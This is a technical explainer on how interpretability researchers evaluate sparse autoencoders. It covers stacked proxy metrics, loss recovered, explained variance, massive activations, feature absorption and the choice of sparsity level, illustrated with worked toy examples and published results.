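# Stacked proxies in interpretability research: how errors combine across layers of evaluation

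## What interpretability researchers want to know and what they measure instead

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers design a language model's training process, but nobody writes the algorithms that the trained model runs, which are implicit in its weights. A researcher who could recover these algorithms might predict the model's behaviour on untested inputs, or check it for dangerous reasoning before release.

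Nobody can directly measure how close an interpretability method comes to its goal, so researchers measure other quantities that are easier to measure and that they have some reason to think correlate with it. Such a quantity is a *proxy*, and the thing of interest is the *target*. In interpretability, the proxies form a chain. Researchers justify the first by its link to the second and the second by its link to the third, and only the last is directly tied to the target. These are called *stacked proxies*.

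### What would count as an explanation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. The review mentions a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do these sums with simple carries, but the network used a Fourier transform, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. An account like this meets the criteria for a valid mechanistic explanation in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025): it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a causal chain step by step, and yields predictions that could turn out wrong.

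Researchers usually explain a large language model in terms of *features*, the concepts or variables that the model itself represents. No list of a model's true features exists, and there is no agreed definition from which to draw one up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They rejected "any function of the input" as too broad, and "any property that humans understand" because it leaves out concepts that humans have yet to grasp. They settled on "any property to which a sufficiently large network reliably devotes a neuron", while conceding that this is slightly circular. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) still start from the fact that nobody observes the full set of concepts in an open-ended language model or how they map onto the model's parts. A researcher who proposes a set of features therefore cannot check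 it against the true ones.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. In a transformer, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the *residual stream*. Researchers usually can't understand a layer by looking at its individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up its activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

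The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks with five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

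Because the directions overlap, the reading of one feature picks up part of the others. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with value 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. A nonlinear step can filter out these small false readings, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it also shrinks the true ones. The filtering works as long as few features are active at once. It is much easier in high dimensions, because an *n*-dimensional space has only *n* perpendicular directions, while the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

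Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones, and Sharkey and colleagues left open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, and one can try to recover that set. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this inference and identifies the task as a known problem, sparse dictionary learning. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a *latent* rather than a "feature" because it may not match any feature of the model.

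In the notation of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the encoder computes how active each latent is, the decoder rebuilds the activation, and training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_D$ are the latents' directions, each of length 1. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the *L1 norm* of the latent activations, here just their sum, times a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. (Without the fixed length, an SAE could dodge the penalty by making the activations small and the directions long.)

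A small example shows how the two terms of the loss are calculated. The activations are two-dimensional, and the three latents have directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder's rows are $(1,-1)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(3,3)$, with biases 0, 0 and −16, and the decoder bias is zero. For $x = (3,4)$ the encoder's sums are −1, −2 and 5, so after the ReLU $h = (0,0,5)$. The decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3,4)$, which reconstructs $x$ exactly. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is $0 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

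A different encoder might have produced $h = (3,4,0)$. That also rebuilds $(3,4)$ exactly, but its loss is 0.7, so training favours using only the third latent. Suppose the first axis is the model's feature for cats and the second its feature for cars. For Elhage and colleagues, any definition of a feature should respect the intuition that *cat* and *car* are two features and *cat+car* is a mixture. On a text that mentions both, the loss is lower when a single latent represents the mixture. Neither term of the loss measures what the rest of the model does with the activation.

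Real SAEs work the same way but are larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token.

### The chain, link by link

For single latents, researchers can do something close to a direct check. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that seemed to stand for Arabic script, which a program can recognise from its character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. But they chose this latent because it was easy to analyse. There is no comparable test for "text about fantasy games", and no one can do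 this by hand for 34 million latents. What researchers do instead looks roughly like this:

| Stage | What researchers measure | Belief behind the step to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Squared error plus λ times the L1 norm | A low loss means few active latents and a reconstruction that the model can run on |
| Cheap metrics | L0, explained variance, loss recovered | If a few latents rebuild an activation, each stands for one describable thing |
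| Legibility ratings | How well a written description of a latent predicts where it is active | Latents that people can describe match concepts that the model uses |
| Concept benchmarks | Whether a few latents capture a concept that people have labelled, such as sentiment | Labelled concepts are a fair sample of those that matter in practice |
| Downstream tasks | Success at a job that one can state without mentioning interpretability | Success where someone can check the result carries over to where nobody can |
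| Understanding that supports a safety decision | Nothing directly: this is the target | |

The order is an idealisation. Plenty of papers jump from the second row to the fifth, or stop at the second.

The cheap metrics need defining. *L0* is the average number of latents active per token. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

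where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. *Loss recovered* concerns the model's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The toy SAE scores perfectly on the first two. Give it three tokens with activations $(3,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(3,4)$, and it rebuilds each one exactly with a single latent, for an L0 of 1 and an explained variance of 1. Delete the first latent and the token $(3,0)$ comes back as $(0,0)$. Explained variance drops to 0.46, while L0 *improves* to 0.67, which is why papers report the two together. For Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, explained variance was at least 65%.

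Training penalizes L1 instead of L0, the quantity of interest, because L0 gives gradient descent no signal. Gradient descent works by following small changes, and L0 only counts active latents, so it stays the same when an activation moves from 5 to 4.9. L1 does change, and it usually falls when latents switch off. But a lower L1 can come with a higher L0. One latent at 10 has an L1 norm of 10 and an L0 of 1, while four latents at 1 each have an L1 norm of 4 and an L0 of 4. The L1 penalty also falls when an active latent shrinks without switching off, which leaves L0 unchanged. In the toy case, lowering the third latent from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so training pulls the latent slightly below its true value.

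Researchers care about L0 mainly as a sign that latents will be interpretable, so L1 is a proxy for a proxy. Templeton and colleagues found that, with a reasonable choice of $\lambda$, a low training loss tended to go with interpretable latents and a better L0. They called the loss a useful but imperfect proxy and had little confidence that it was the best one. Judging which values of $\lambda$ are reasonable also requires some criterion other than the loss.

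Inferring legibility from easily computed metrics relies on superposition. If the model's features are sparse, the true dictionary gives a sparse code, but a sparse code need not come from the true dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal nothing about the model, because it would hold one latent per activation. The toy SAE already does this, with three latents for three tokens.

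Legibility in turn covers only part of what a good decomposition needs. Bricken and colleagues set three criteria: one can describe when a latent is active, one can describe its effects on later layers in a way that fits the first description, and the latents together account for much of what the layer does. The standard rating, in which a language model writes a description and a judge uses it to predict activations, tests only the first. A latent could pass and have no influence on the output. Zhang and Wang also object that most evaluations weight latents equally, although a few account for a disproportionate share of the activation. Across the SAEs they examined, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. They also found that the latents with the largest shares tended to be less interpretable than the rest.

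Concept benchmarks start from a concept that people have labelled and look for latents that capture it, typically by training a linear classifier on a few of those latents. This rules out latents that can be described but are useless for the purpose at hand. It also restricts the test to labelled concepts, which Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge are a small part of what a language model represents. The SAE's dictionary may also lack the concept needed for a practical task. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack good latents for *refusing a harmful request*, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have them.

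Performance on downstream tasks is the closest measure researchers now have to what they want to know. Sharkey and colleagues consider the most demanding form of validation to be achieving an engineering goal *competitively*, in a fair comparison with other methods on real tasks that nobody has cherry-picked. In 2025, they described such evaluations as still relatively uncommon. Even when a method does best in such a comparison, someone who must decide whether a model is concealing its intentions has no correct answer to check against at the time, and must trust that a method that worked on checkable problems also works on this one.

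### An older warning about stand-ins

The worry predates SAEs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, for example by measuring whether doctors make better diagnoses when given an explanation. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, for instance by asking laypeople to predict a model's output from an explanation. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people and scores some formal property of the explanation.

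They did not simply rank these from good to bad, because functional tests are fast and a study with human subjects would sometimes be premature or unethical. But they considered functional tests most appropriate once someone has validated the property with people. For example, they wrote that when a paper shows its method is sparser than the alternatives, the result assumes that human experiments have already shown sparsity to be desirable.

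L0 and explained variance are functionally-grounded in this sense, and ratings by human readers are human-grounded. Ratings by a language model fall in between, since the model replaces the human reader. These categories fit mechanistic explanations imperfectly, because Doshi-Velez and Kim cared about whether explanations help people, and a mechanistic explanation must also be true of the network. Their main open problem still applies. They wanted a large table of measured performance, with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, to learn which proxies suit which applications. They expected it to be expensive, since each cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

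### Two ways for a link to fail

Some proxies fail to track their target from the start. Bricken and colleagues first looked for a single number to guide their work and tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together. This number did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents looked to them, so they instead used a mixture of manual inspection, how often latents fired, reconstruction error and toy models with known answers.

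Other proxies track the target until someone optimises them. This is Goodhart's law, which Neth states in *Against Proxy Optimization*: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. His example has two goods, $x$ and $y$, whose true value is $x + y$. Resources are limited ($2^x + 2^y \le 20$, with neither good below zero), and the proxy is $x$ alone. Maximising $x$ leads to about $(4.25, 0)$, worth 4.25. That is a loss for someone who starts at $(3,3)$, worth 6, but a small gain for someone who starts at $(2,2)$, worth 4. So the harm depends on the starting point, and an early improvement from optimising a proxy is weak evidence that further optimisation will help. Sharkey and colleagues think sparsity also breaks down as a proxy for interpretability under enough optimisation pressure, and they allow that no proxy metric may be sufficient.

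A proxy that never worked and one that fails only under optimisation require different checks. Researchers can detect the first by taking a varied set of ordinary SAEs and checking whether those that score better on the proxy are also better on the next measure up. The second can easily pass this test, because it fails only on SAEs that have been heavily optimised for the proxy. Detecting it requires repeating the comparison on those SAEs, which are the ones researchers publish and use.

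## Loss recovered: a high score on a damaged model

Of the cheap metrics, loss recovered is the only one that involves running the language model. A researcher feeds the model ordinary text, replaces the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and lets the later layers carry on from there. If the model still predicts the next token well, the reconstruction presumably contains what those layers need. Karvonen and colleagues define the score as

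$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Each term is a cross-entropy loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the original model, $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. A score of 1 means the reconstruction adds no loss, and 0 means it is no better than zeros.

Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE inserted and 13 with the layer zeroed. The score is (3 − 13)/(2 − 13) = 10/11, or about 91%, which understates the damage. Cross-entropy is a logarithm, so a loss of $L$ corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-L}$ for the correct token. That probability falls from about 13.5% in the original model to about 5% with the SAE inserted.

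The score is high because zeroing the layer does so much damage. The residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed about the text, and without it the later layers have almost nothing to predict from. Ordinary degradation adds little loss by comparison. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a public record of an SAE for Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, lists a loss of 2.94 for the original model, 3.05 with the SAE and 12.44 with the layer zeroed. A model would get about 12.44 by spreading its probability evenly over 250,000 tokens, roughly Gemma's whole vocabulary. The SAE scores 0.99 on loss recovered, although its explained variance is only 0.75.

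The choice of baseline affects comparisons between layers or components, but not the ranking of SAEs for the same layer of the same model, where a lower $H^*$ always means a higher score. An SAE that raises the loss by 1 scores 91% where zeroing raises it by 11, and 50% where zeroing raises it by 2.

Loss also depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the original model gives three candidates 50%, 40% and 10%, and with the SAE inserted it gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If the first candidate comes next, the loss is unchanged. *KL divergence*, $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, compares the whole distributions and is 0.42 here. Over a lot of text, the two measures can still agree closely. For the Gemma SAE, the KL divergence is 0.10 and the increase in loss is 0.11.

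### The damage in training compute

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and reported a loss recovered of 98.2%. But with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They considered compute the more natural measure, because loss recovered uses zeroing the activations as its baseline, and even a very poor reconstruction can score well against that.

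A made-up scaling curve shows how both figures can be right. Let the loss of a family of models be $L = 1 + C^{-0.1}$, where $C$ is training compute as a fraction of the original model's. At $C = 1$ the loss is 2, as in the example above. A loss of 3 requires $C^{-0.1} = 2$, so $C = 2^{-10}$, or about a thousandth. The SAE that recovered 91% of the loss therefore gives the original model the same loss as one trained with 99.9% less compute. A model with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.26, which counts as 97.6% recovered, and a model with half the compute has a loss of 2.07, or 99.3%. Nearly all the differences a researcher would care about fall within the last three percentage points.

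In 2024, critics of loss recovered considered the GPT-4 SAE, which kept a tenth of the compute, the best result they knew of. They guessed that most other SAEs kept between 1% and 10%, though few papers published enough numbers to check. They also noted that these figures are for one SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation through the model requires inserting several SAEs, which may do more damage.

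Other researchers replied that scaling curves are hard to fit. Converting loss to compute requires losses from smaller models trained in the same way, and the result depends heavily on the fit. If the exponent in the made-up curve were 0.05, the loss that now corresponds to a tenth of the compute would correspond to a hundredth. Some researchers accepted the damage but doubted that it shows much about whether an SAE is useful. An SAE could omit a large part of what the model represents and still contain the latents that a particular task needs, so one should test it on tasks. Such tests help less with concealed intentions, where there is no known answer to test against.

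Loss may also understate the damage in large models. Most next-token predictions are easy, and a large model that had lost most of its internal structure might still get the common ones roughly right. The same increase in loss could then mean more damage in GPT-4 than in a small model.

The 10% figure is more than two years old, and GPT-4 is an old model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used the figure to illustrate how much inserting an SAE degrades a model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models and reported the plain increase in loss, which avoids the zeroing baseline. They saw no consensus on a reliable metric of SAE quality, and listed how much SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice as an open problem.

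### Errors of equal size, unequal damage

Training minimises squared error, and within one family of SAEs, a smaller error means less damage to the model. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents, the increase in loss followed a clean power law in the squared error. But at the same squared error, their TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* most active latents, did less damage than SAEs with other activation functions. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on the outputs of single components, although both left roughly the same share of variance unexplained.

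In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors are worse than other errors of the same size. The experiment used about 2 million tokens of text and SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Gurnee replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction and, separately, with a random point at the same distance from the true activation, then compared the effects on the model's predictions. Depending on the layer, the reconstruction raised loss and KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. SAEs tend to produce vectors that are too short, but this did not explain the gap, because shortening the true activation by the same amount had almost no effect. The gap also remained when Gurnee changed only one token's activation, so it did not come from errors accumulating over many tokens.

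Whether this result is pathological depends on what counts as an ordinary error. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, but real activations do not fill the space evenly. Gurnee noted at the time that this might explain the result. Suppose that activations vary in only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and that the rest have little effect on the model's output. On average, half of a random error's squared length then falls in dimensions that matter little. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to squared length, so an ordinary error of the same size within the 500 dimensions would raise it about twice as much as the random one.

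Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the experiment with more realistic errors. They took the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data and scaled it to the same length ε. If activations are sums of feature directions, such a difference is too. They reproduced Gurnee's gap for errors in evenly random directions, but it mostly disappeared with the realistic errors, though results varied considerably by layer. A second version, which used pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, gave similar results.

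So in GPT-2 small, SAE errors are about as harmful as other errors that resemble differences between activations. This makes them less mysterious, but it also confirms that one error can do several times as much damage as another of the same length. *End-to-end* SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, demonstrate this more directly. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have a large squared error but a low KL divergence.

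The errors also follow patterns. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length). Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones, which is a reason to doubt that adding latents will eventually eliminate the errors.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

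Explained variance has no zeroing baseline, but it can overstate a sparse autoencoder's quality even more than loss recovered does, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows. Language models produce a few extremely large values, called *massive activations*, in a small number of dimensions and token positions. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

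An SAE can get nearly the maximum score by reconstructing that one direction almost perfectly. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but they missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Because that variance is only about 0.1% of the total, missing a third of it barely lowers the score, even though most of the information about the text would be there.

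The same effect distorts a common way of finding important latents, which is to delete each one and measure how much the loss rises. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Delisle and Tan's explanation is that several latents together reconstruct the dominant direction, and their contributions in other directions cancel out. Deleting one disrupts the cancellation, so the loss rises sharply even if that latent represents nothing in particular.

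Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. At the same sparsity, this reduced the damage to the model by up to 44%. The problem is smaller where the variance is less concentrated, as in the last layer of one model they checked. It is also smaller for several published SAEs whose developers normalised the activations first.

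### Equal error and equal sparsity, different information

Two SAEs with identical squared error and identical L0 can still preserve different information. Deshpande (2026) proves this with a two-dimensional example in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*. Information here means what a *readout* can recover, where a readout is a new linear predictor that a researcher fits to the reconstructions.

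Suppose two tokens have activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where the first coordinate represents cats and the second represents cars. One SAE reconstructs them as $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the other as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$. Both use one latent per token and have a total squared error of 0.25. A readout that should give 1 for the cat token and 0 for the car token is then fitted using *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights. With Deshpande's penalty of 0.5, the readout gives the cat token 0.5 when fitted to the original activations or the second SAE's reconstructions, but $1.5^2/(1.5^2+1) \approx 0.69$ when fitted to the first SAE's. For a car readout, the two SAEs' results are reversed. Averaged over all possible readouts, the SAEs do equally well, so only someone who knows which concept they need has a reason to prefer one.

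The example is mild. The first SAE's cat readout is closer to the correct answer of 1, and counts as distorted because it differs from what the original activations support. Without a penalty on its weights, the readout could rescale to remove the difference. A harsher case adds a third token at $(0,0)$. The first SAE returns zeros for the cat token, the second returns zeros for the car token, and both reconstruct everything else exactly. Squared error and L0 are again equal, but no readout of any kind can distinguish the cat token from the third token in the first SAE's output.

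Deshpande also measured how much room this leaves in practice by adding a term to the training loss that penalises changes in readouts. In three pairs of SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, the extra term reduced readout distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% and left squared error the same or very slightly lower. The new SAEs also preserved the model's predictions on ordinary text a little better. But they were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate on a test in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. In a single pair of SAEs for another small model, classifiers restricted to five latents did slightly worse with the new method. These effects are modest and the models are small, but some measures improved and others worsened at essentially the same reconstruction error. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably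 predict their other metrics.

Perfect reconstruction would settle all of these disputes about damage, and it is trivial to achieve. Give each coordinate of the activation two latents, one for positive values and one for negative:

$$x = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

For GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, this takes 1,536 latents and no training. Loss recovered and explained variance are both exactly 1, the model keeps all of its effective compute, and every readout is preserved. But the SAE only copies the model's own coordinates, which are what needed explaining. Of the metrics that take little compute, only L0 reveals the problem, with about 768 latents active on every token, compared with about 32 in Deshpande's SAEs.

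## Sparsity: features distorted by the training objective

The sparsity requirement is the only thing that stops an SAE from copying the model's coordinates. But it also pulls the SAE away from the model's own features wherever another dictionary gives a sparser description.

### Every pig is a mammal

Karvonen and colleagues illustrate the problem with pigs and mammals. Suppose a model has a feature for mammals with direction $(1,0)$ and a feature for pigs with direction $(0,1)$. Every pig is a mammal, so a token about a pig has the activation $(1,1)$. A token about any other mammal has $(1,0)$, and all remaining tokens have $(0,0)$. Two different SAEs reconstruct all of these exactly:

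| | Honest dictionary | Sparser dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| First latent | Direction (1, 0), active on all mammals | Direction (1, 0), active on all mammals except pigs |
| Second latent | Direction (0, 1), active on pigs | Direction (0.71, 0.71), active on pigs |
| Active latents on a pig token | 2 | 1 |
| L1 norm on a pig token | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents over ten mammal tokens, two of them pigs | 12 | 10 |

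An ordinary encoder can produce the second column. With the row $(1,-1)$, the first latent's sum is 1 for a cow and 0 for a pig. With the row $(0, 1.41)$, the second latent's sum is 0 for a cow and 1.41 for a pig. Neither SAE makes any reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term. Under either an L0 or an L1 penalty, that term is lower for the SAE whose "mammal" latent does not activate on pigs.

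*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this *feature absorption* because the latent for the specific concept has absorbed the direction of the general one. Absorption depends on the specific concept implying the general one. If a token could be about a pig without being about a mammal, its activation would be $(0,1)$, and the sparser SAE would wrongly return $(1,1)$.

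Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. They then made one feature occur only alongside a more common one, without changing its overall frequency. The SAE now learned the absorbed solution for that pair and the correct latents for the other two features. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, so better optimisation would not remove it.

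A researcher who looks at the texts that activate the first latent will find only mammals and reasonably label it "mammal", but the latent misses every pig when used as a mammal detector. Chanin and colleagues consider this a particular problem for concepts such as deceptive behaviour, where users need to know that a latent detects every case.

### First letters

Finding absorption in a real model requires a concept whose correct label is known for thousands of tokens, so Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, asked for the first letter of another word, and recorded the activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that detects a labelled concept from activations. They then looked for the latent most similar to each probe in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs with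 about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The latents identified first letters less well than the probes did in every one of these SAEs.

In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 appears to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases and is at most 1, is 0.81. But it does not activate on the word "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, activates instead. Latent 1085's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the probe's "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's does, but latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

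To check that the model relied on this, Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085, the latent for "short", to zero. This reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than deleting any other latent did. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before deleting it, the effect was no longer significant. So the model used the information that "short" starts with S, and the SAE had stored that information in latent 1085.

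They turned this into a metric, the *absorption rate*. For each letter, they identified the main latent, or several if the SAE had split the letter into, say, upper and lower case. They collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents. A word counted as absorbed if deleting one other latent affected the answer much more than deleting any of the rest, and if that latent's direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe got right.

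Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Width probably matters because a wider SAE has room for more latents devoted to single words, and each of these latents can absorb a letter. At low L0, the letter latents missed many words but seldom fired on wrong ones. Raising L0 let them catch most words but also made them fire on many wrong ones.

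The rate is probably an underestimate for first letters, since it ignores cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. The measure also fails after layer 17, because the model has already moved the letter information to a later token, so deleting latents at the word has little effect. Karvonen and colleagues later extended the measure to partial absorption and to all layers. However, first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because a word like "short" always starts with S, while few specific words or topics strictly imply deception. The experiments show that absorption happens in real SAEs, but not how much it affects the concepts a safety researcher would look for.

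### Too few active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features active in the model itself. An SAE with an L0 below this value has too few active latents to represent each feature separately, and it can reduce the resulting error by mixing features that tend to occur together. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, lowering it to get a simpler description in exchange for some reconstruction accuracy.

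Suppose an SAE can activate only one latent on tokens that contain feature A, which has direction $(1,0)$. Half of these tokens also contain feature B, which has direction $(0,1)$ and is rare elsewhere. If the latent for A has the correct direction, the squared error is 0 on tokens with A alone and 1 on tokens with both, for an average of 0.5. If the latent's direction tilts to $(0.8, 0.6)$, the errors are 0.36 and 0.04, for an average of 0.2. The tilted latent has a lower average error because it adds some of B to every reconstruction, and B is present on half of the tokens.

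Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2, and the first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. They used *BatchTopK* SAEs, which keep the most active latents across a whole batch of tokens, so L0 can be a fraction. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct solution even though it started there. The latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended *not* to occur with the others, those latents acquired a negative component of it.

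Negative correlations between features may cause more trouble than positive ones, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

A larger experiment had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, every SAE latent was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 18, some latents were also mixtures, but many were still correct. Setting L0 too low therefore did more widespread damage than setting it too high, although researchers have usually considered a low L0 safer.

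The usual way of comparing SAEs hides this. Papers that propose a new design typically plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the design with the better curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand from the 50 true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong latents. At every L0 they tried below 11, the trained SAE explained more variance than the correct one, and at an L0 of 1 or 2 it explained more than twice as much. Anyone who used the plot to choose between them would discard the correct SAE. Below the true L0, SAEs score better when their latents can each stand in for several features, but researchers want each latent to represent only one.

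Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from how strongly the latents' directions align with arbitrary activations. If each latent represents a single feature, most latents should be nearly perpendicular to most activations, whereas a latent that mixes features will overlap with many of them. On the artificial data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. In a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers limited to a few latents also performed best at an L0 of about 200.

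Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. McDougall and colleagues later released the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with target L0s between 10 and 150, all below that estimate, though for different models. The estimate's agreement with the classifiers makes it more credible, but both are proxies. There may also be no single correct L0. Some of the Gemma latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed, which suggests that the best threshold differs between latents.

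### 3,200 known features

Even the correct L0 does not guarantee the correct features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, which is more crowded than in earlier tests of this kind. The features had random directions, and 20 were active on average. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. They then measured how closely the nearest latent matched each true direction, using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

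They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs switch off any latent below a learned threshold, and Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries of increasing size.

| Firing rates of the true features | Explained variance | Features recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Features recovered by TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: each active on 0.625% of samples | About 67% for the three designs that failed | Almost none | 99.9% |
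| Realistic: from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000 | About 71% for all four | 7–9% | 43% |

With constant rates, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a feature as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. TopK recovered nearly all of them from the same kind of data, so the data contained enough information to identify the features, and the other designs failed to find them. Without the TopK result, interference between features could have explained the failure. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so 20 active features together add noise of roughly $0.1 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$ to the reading of any one feature, whose true value is around 1.

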